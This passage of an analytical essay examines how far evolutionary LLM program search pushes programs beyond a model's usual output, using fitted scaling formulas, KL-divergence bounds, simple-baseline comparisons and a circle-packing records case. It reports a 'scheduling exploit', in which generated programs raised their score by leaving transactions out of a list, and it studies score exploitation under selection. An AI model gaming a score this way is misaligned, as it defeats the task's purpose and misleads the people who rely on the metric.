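All three have to account for programs that are likely given their parent but very unlikely from the bare prompt. With a 300-line parent in its prompt, the model may copy 295 lines and change five, whereas from the bare prompt it would have to write all 300. The scheduling exploit fits this pattern, since the model had to find it only once in a run and could then copy it. In the worst of the scheduling runs that Oved and colleagues audited, over a third of the candidates had the exploit's score.

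Any particular 300-line program, even an ordinary one, is very unlikely to come from the bare prompt, so a tiny probability doesn't make a program extreme. When Pelleriti and colleagues replayed prompts, they almost never got the same program back.

Multiplying the probabilities along a lineage is misleading for the same reason. In one Heilbronn run by Xing and colleagues, the model wrote 42 rounds of invalid programs before its first valid one. The search then accepted 13 further improvements, about one every 33 rounds, and reached 0.951 by round 470. Multiplying 13 one-in-33 chances gives roughly one in 10²⁰, but that leaves out the huge number of other routes to equally good programs, and the model might also write one directly. It makes more sense to estimate the probability of a whole class of programs, such as all those that score at least 0.951.

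### Counting independent samples

The formula that Xing and colleagues fitted to the score gap gives a rough count. From the same starting value, the gap shrinks as *T*^*a* over *T* rounds of one child and as *N*^*b* over *N* independent draws, so the two searches reach the same average score when

*N* = *T*^(*a*/*b*).

For the 8-billion-parameter model on circle packing, the exponent *a*/*b* is 0.602/0.496, or about 1.21, so 128 successive steps equal about 361 independent draws. On min-max distance the exponent is 0.72, so 128 steps equal only about 32 draws.

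| Task | Model | *a*/*b* | Draws equal to 128 steps | Most draws tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | Qwen3 1.7B | 0.86 | 66 | 128 |
| Circle packing | Qwen3 4B | 1.21 | 355 | 128 |
| Circle packing | Qwen3 8B | 1.21 | 361 | 512 |
| Circle packing | Qwen3 14B | 1.18 | 314 | 512 |
| Min-max distance | Qwen3 4B | 1.69 | 3,560 | 128 |
| Min-max distance | Qwen3 8B | 0.72 | 32 | 512 |
| Min-max distance | Qwen3 14B | 1.44 | 1,070 | 512 |
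| Heilbronn | Qwen3 8B | 2.16 | 36,000 | 512 |

The experiments included single rounds of independent draws, so the formula is based on data from both kinds of search. In these draws, though, the model rewrote the starting program, which isn't quite the same as writing from a bare prompt. In four rows, the formula gives a larger number of draws than Xing and colleagues tried: both rows for the 4-billion model, the 14-billion model on min-max distance, and Heilbronn. Those figures mean little more than that the number is beyond the tested range.

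The Heilbronn figure is also too high because the formula overestimates how well the deepest searches did. The measured average after 512 rounds, 0.644, corresponds to about 16,000 draws. Even the figures within the tested range are rough. For the 8-billion-parameter model on circle packing, 128 steps would equal about 650 draws if the exponent were 10 per cent higher, and about 200 if it were 10 per cent lower.

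The measured averages at 512 calls at least match in direction. With the 8-billion model, successive steps did better than independent draws on circle packing and Heilbronn, but clearly worse on min-max distance, where single runs got stuck on poor designs. With the 14-billion model, successive steps did better on min-max distance too, averaging 0.974 compared with 0.867 for independent draws.

In the fitted curve, the equivalent number of draws grows much more slowly than it would if selection multiplied it by a constant every round. On circle packing, doubling the number of rounds multiplies the equivalent draws by about 2.3. But the fit can't rule out exponential growth, because a formula of this shape can't produce it. Xing and colleagues did test formulas with extra squared terms, which fitted noticeably better in two of five cases.

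With several children per round, the formula's coefficient *c* matters too, and *T* rounds of *N* children equal

*N* × *T*^(*a*/*b* + (*c*/*b*) ln *N*)

independent draws. For the 8-billion model, six rounds of 17 come out at about 200 draws on circle packing and 390 on min-max distance. So 102 calls do the work of two to four times as many.

On some tasks, independent sampling nearly stops improving, and the sample count can become enormous. Oved and colleagues report how much the best score rose when they last doubled the number of independent samples. The last column below assumes that every further doubling would raise the best score by the same percentage.

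| Task | Gain from the last doubling | Evolution's lead at equal tokens | Samples needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.38% | about 0 | no more |
| Cloudcast | 3.63% | −1 to 5% | up to 2.6 times as many |
| Transaction scheduling | 0.44% | 2 to 4% | 20 to 500 times as many |
| Heilbronn | 1.37% | 23 to 28% | 38,000 to 290,000 times as many |
| Circle packing | 0.00% | 1 to 4% | no number at this rate |

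The assumption favors sampling, because gains usually shrink near a ceiling. But each gain comes from a single pool of programs, so luck affects it. I trust the contrast between Cloudcast and Heilbronn more than any single figure.

The circle-packing row applies to gpt-5-mini with one particular prompt, and a score that is out of reach for that model may well be part of another model's usual output. Gideoni and colleagues drew independent programs from Gemini 2.5 Pro and reached a sum of radii of 2.632, close to the best known 2.636. In an earlier version of the experiment, their prompt included a function for computing the radii, and 1,000 independent samples were enough to find the best known packing.

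### Divergence from an unselected chain

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how far selection moves programs from the model's usual output. It is the average, over the selected programs, of the logarithm of how many times as likely each program is with selection as without it. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. At 3 nats, a typical selected program is about e³, or 20, times as likely as it would be without selection.

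For the best of *k* draws there is a simple formula. Let *u* be the fraction of the model's draws that a program beats. To be selected, the program has to beat *k* − 1 others, so selection makes it *k* *u*^(*k*−1) times as likely. Averaging the logarithm gives

ln *k* − (*k* − 1)/*k*.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives this expression as an upper bound on the divergence, which is exact when no two programs tie. If a model has only a few distinct outputs, taking the best of more draws soon stops changing the result, so the true divergence levels off while the formula keeps growing. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares the true divergence with the formula numerically and proposes an estimate that stays below the formula.

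Picking the best of 102 candidates in one round can move programs at most 3.6 nats from the model's usual output. If a search instead splits the 102 calls into six rounds of 17, with the best candidate of each round becoming the next parent, each round can add up to 1.9 nats, for a total of up to 11.4. A single round would need about 230,000 candidates to reach that total. The 100 rounds of 16 children that Gupta and colleagues used would allow up to 184 nats, equivalent to picking the best of about 10⁸⁰ candidates in one round.

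These figures are upper bounds, so they may overstate the effect of compounding. The 11.4 nats apply to the whole sequence of six parents, and the divergence of the final program alone may be much smaller. If the model ignored the parent in every round, only the last choice would matter, and the final program would be at most 1.9 nats away, which is less than the bound for one round of 102. Ties also reduce the divergence. In the stuck Heilbronn run, nearly every child scored zero, and picking the best of 17 children that all score zero applies no selection.

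The ceiling of 11.4 nats compares the search with an unselected chain, in which the model rewrites a program six times and the system keeps one child at random each time. Six such rewrites could already lead far from what the model writes at first, so the search's distance from the bare prompt could be larger or smaller than 11.4 nats.

The fitted formula gives some idea of how much of the ceiling a search uses. It equates six rounds of 17 draws with a single round of about 200 draws on circle packing and 390 on min-max distance. Single rounds of those sizes would have divergences of at most 4.3 and 5.0 nats, respectively. These figures don't measure the search's own divergence, but they suggest that its scores reflect less than half of the divergence six rounds could reach in principle.

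The order of the two distributions also matters. Averaging over the model's unselected programs instead changes the formula to *k* − 1 − ln *k*, which measures how thoroughly selection has removed ordinary programs. One round of 102 then gives 96 nats and six rounds of 17 give 79, which reverses their ranking. Averaging over the selected programs is better if the concern is unusual outputs.

With an open-weight model, researchers could measure part of this directly by computing the probability of a run's final program under the bare prompt and comparing it with the probabilities of ordinary programs of the same length.

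### Differences in structure

A long search doesn't necessarily lead to an unusual program. On circle packing, the best score among 512 independent rewrites averaged 0.989 over ten runs. Layouts without a numerical optimizer can't score that high, so at least nine of the ten runs must have produced a program that uses one. The search that first called an optimizer in round 438 took that long to reach a method the model can write in a single step.

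Xing and colleagues also found that the scores of programs written directly from the starting program already covered most of the range from 0 to 1, so a single rewrite can change a program's score a lot on these tasks.

The Heilbronn run that reached 0.951 is a better candidate for a distant program, since the best of 512 independent rewrites averaged only 0.339. Its final program starts from 100 randomly disturbed arrangements, treats the sides of the triangle as hard limits, and replaces the smallest triangle area with a smooth approximation that is easier to optimize. According to Xing and colleagues, these three choices separate it from every stuck program on the task. All three are standard techniques in numerical optimization, so the program is unusual for combining them.

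The short lineages, the restored lines and the success of tuning mid-run programs in Pelleriti and colleagues' data also suggest that many final programs stay close to earlier ones. But these programs could still differ from the model's unselected output. To test whether they do, someone could mix final programs with the best independent programs for the same task and have judges sort them by method without knowing their origin.

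### Simple searches that rival elaborate ones

If long chains of careful selection carried programs far beyond the model's usual output, a search without them should do much worse. Gideoni and colleagues tested this in February 2026 with two simple baselines. One samples programs independently and keeps the best. The other, *sequential conditioned sampling*, samples a batch of programs, then prompts the model for the next batch with three of them and their scores. It picks the three at random from the programs that ran successfully, so a higher score doesn't make a program more likely to be chosen.

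| Domain | Elaborate system | Budget | Independent sampling at least as good | Sequential sampling at least as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical bounds | ShinkaEvolve | $20 per problem | 4 of 9 problems | 6 of 9 problems |
| Kaggle machine-learning competitions | AIDE | 24 hours each | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Heuristic programming contests | ShinkaEvolve | 50 programs each | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
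| Scaffolds for competition mathematics | ShinkaEvolve, ADAS | 50 scaffolds for independent sampling, about 60 for ShinkaEvolve, up to 90 for ADAS | about level with ShinkaEvolve | not tested |

On the mathematical problems, $20 paid for 500 to 800 ShinkaEvolve generations. Sequential sampling ran in trials of ten batches of 20 programs, each starting from scratch, and matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published bounds on four of the nine problems. Every program in these trials was at most nine batches after the trial's first batch, so those scores can't depend on long chains.

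ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so its result on any single problem could easily be bad luck. The pattern across four domains is stronger evidence. Gideoni and colleagues expect it to hold at much larger budgets. They cite a later study by Tsoukalas and colleagues, in which a very simple pipeline competed with AlphaEvolve at finding formal proofs, on budgets of hundreds of dollars per experiment.

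On the kissing number problem in 11 dimensions, both simple baselines found 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve found 402, while AlphaEvolve reported 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge in its set-up, so selection can't explain the whole difference. Still, $20 of independent sampling missed a result that a bigger effort could reach.

Choices made before the search began sometimes mattered more than the search method. On an uncertainty inequality, where lower is better, every method stopped at 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues let the programs use a larger class of functions, every method reached 0.3482 for the same $20. ShinkaEvolve found the best known circle packing in all three runs with its own detailed prompt, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt.

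### Ten circle-packing records for $28

*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) describes an even simpler system that set new records, a script of about 400 lines with no evolutionary database. The script keeps one champion program and shows it to Claude Fable 5.1 with a scoreboard and the last dozen ideas. The model writes a complete replacement, which the script keeps only if its total score is higher. In one night on a home computer, for $27.72, the system improved 10 of the 12 packings it attempted. Packomania, a public database of the best known packings, accepted all 10. The new packings had between 101 and 114 circles and beat the old records by 2.4 to 5.4 per cent.

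The search contributed much less than the headline suggests. Sander's log shows that the starting program beat all ten records before the model proposed any changes. The ten sums of radii rose by 2.59 in total, and the model's changes added 0.59 across all 12 packings, so at least three quarters of the 2.59 gain came from the starting program.

The old records were also weak. Those for 102, 103, 105 and 106 circles were all lower than the record for 101. Adding tiny circles to the gaps in the 101-circle packing would have beaten them. On the heavily studied 26-circle problem, the system came close to the record but didn't beat it.

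Nearly all of the improvement also came early. The first five iterations cost $4.96 and added 0.57, while the other nine cost $22.76 and added 0.02. Sander calls several of the model's changes genuine innovations, such as starting from a hexagonal lattice, or removing weak circles and reinserting them elsewhere. He adds that a human expert would recognize some of them as sound, which again suggests that the model usefully combined familiar methods.

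### Elaborate machinery and feedback

These results are evidence against using islands, archives and complicated rules for choosing parents, but much weaker evidence against using feedback. Sander's script shows the model the best program so far and the results of earlier ideas, and he reports no comparison with independent draws. Sequential sampling shows the model three earlier programs and their scores, so the model can do some of the selection itself by copying from the best one.

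Only independent sampling removes feedback, and it did somewhat worse than sequential sampling. On the nine mathematical problems, sequential sampling found a better bound on four, an equal one on three and a worse one on two. It also did better in seven of the ten Kaggle competitions. Its overall record of eleven wins and five losses could be due to chance. The independent version also used some feedback on Kaggle, because the model's first attempts almost never ran and Gideoni and colleagues had to let it debug them.

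Yang and Shi (2026), in *Lineage Is Memory*, tested more directly the value of building on earlier results. They had a model improve prompts and short programs in two ways. In one, the model edited the best version so far in each round. In the other, it went back to the starting version each round and received feedback on that version's errors. Both methods were limited to 8 evaluations for prompts and 12 for programs, with ten runs per setting.

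Editing the best version raised accuracy on fresh test cases by an average of 0.238 across seven tasks with GPT-4.1 mini, and by 0.222 across five tasks with a Claude model. With only four raw errors, this method beat the other method by 0.157, even when the other method got a summary of every error. Yang and Shi found no clear gain from using a larger model to write the edits on the three tasks where they tried it.

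This is good evidence that results accumulate over a few rounds, but most of the tasks were built to reward that. They depend on rules or names that the model can learn only from feedback. In one task, the model must write a prompt that sorts bank customers' questions into 12 categories, but the starting prompt doesn't name the categories. Each round of feedback reveals about four names. With an instruction to copy such facts into the prompt, the accumulating version scored 0.856. The version that started over each time kept only four names and scored 0.317, close to the one third expected from knowing four names.

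Without feedback, the model might need an astronomical number of samples to produce the finished bank prompt, because it would have to guess 12 exact names. By that measure, the prompt is very far from the model's usual output. In style it is very close, since it is a plain list of categories that any bank employee could have written. The search supplied information the model lacked, without pushing anything to an extreme.

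The evidence that feedback helps is more mixed when the model already has the information it needs. It suggests a benefit on Heilbronn and on the mobile-network task in *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs*, but is weak on PRISM and Cloudcast.

### The worry about extreme optimization

Repeated selection can produce programs better than those independent samples from the same model would reach, and on Heilbronn the difference seems large. On most of the other tasks, a few hundred to a few thousand extra samples, or a somewhat better model, would probably do as well. That is a real increase in optimization, but far less than the 10⁸⁰ draws that the divergence formula would allow. None of these comparisons measured a chain of thousands of successive rounds, where gains would have the most opportunity to compound.

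The success of simple systems is no reason to worry less, because relatively few people could apply selection if it needed islands, archives and a large laboratory. Sander's 400-line script suggests that anyone with a scoring function and $30 can run this kind of search, even if most of his records came from the starting program.

Keeping runs short would also be a poor safeguard. Both runs with the full scheduling exploit had probably found it within 40 iterations, and doing more short runs raises the chance that one of them finds such an exploit.

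A program's distance from the model's usual output is a poor guide to how much people should worry about it. The Heilbronn program at 0.951 is far from what the model usually writes, yet it does what its users wanted. The scheduling exploit defeated the purpose of its task with a small change to an ordinary program, which was to leave transactions out of a list. We can't learn much about this danger from tasks like circle packing, because their scores have a ceiling and a valid packing with a higher score is a better packing. Tasks where the score can keep rising after real quality has stopped improving are more worrying, because even modest selection may be enough to produce programs that exploit the score.
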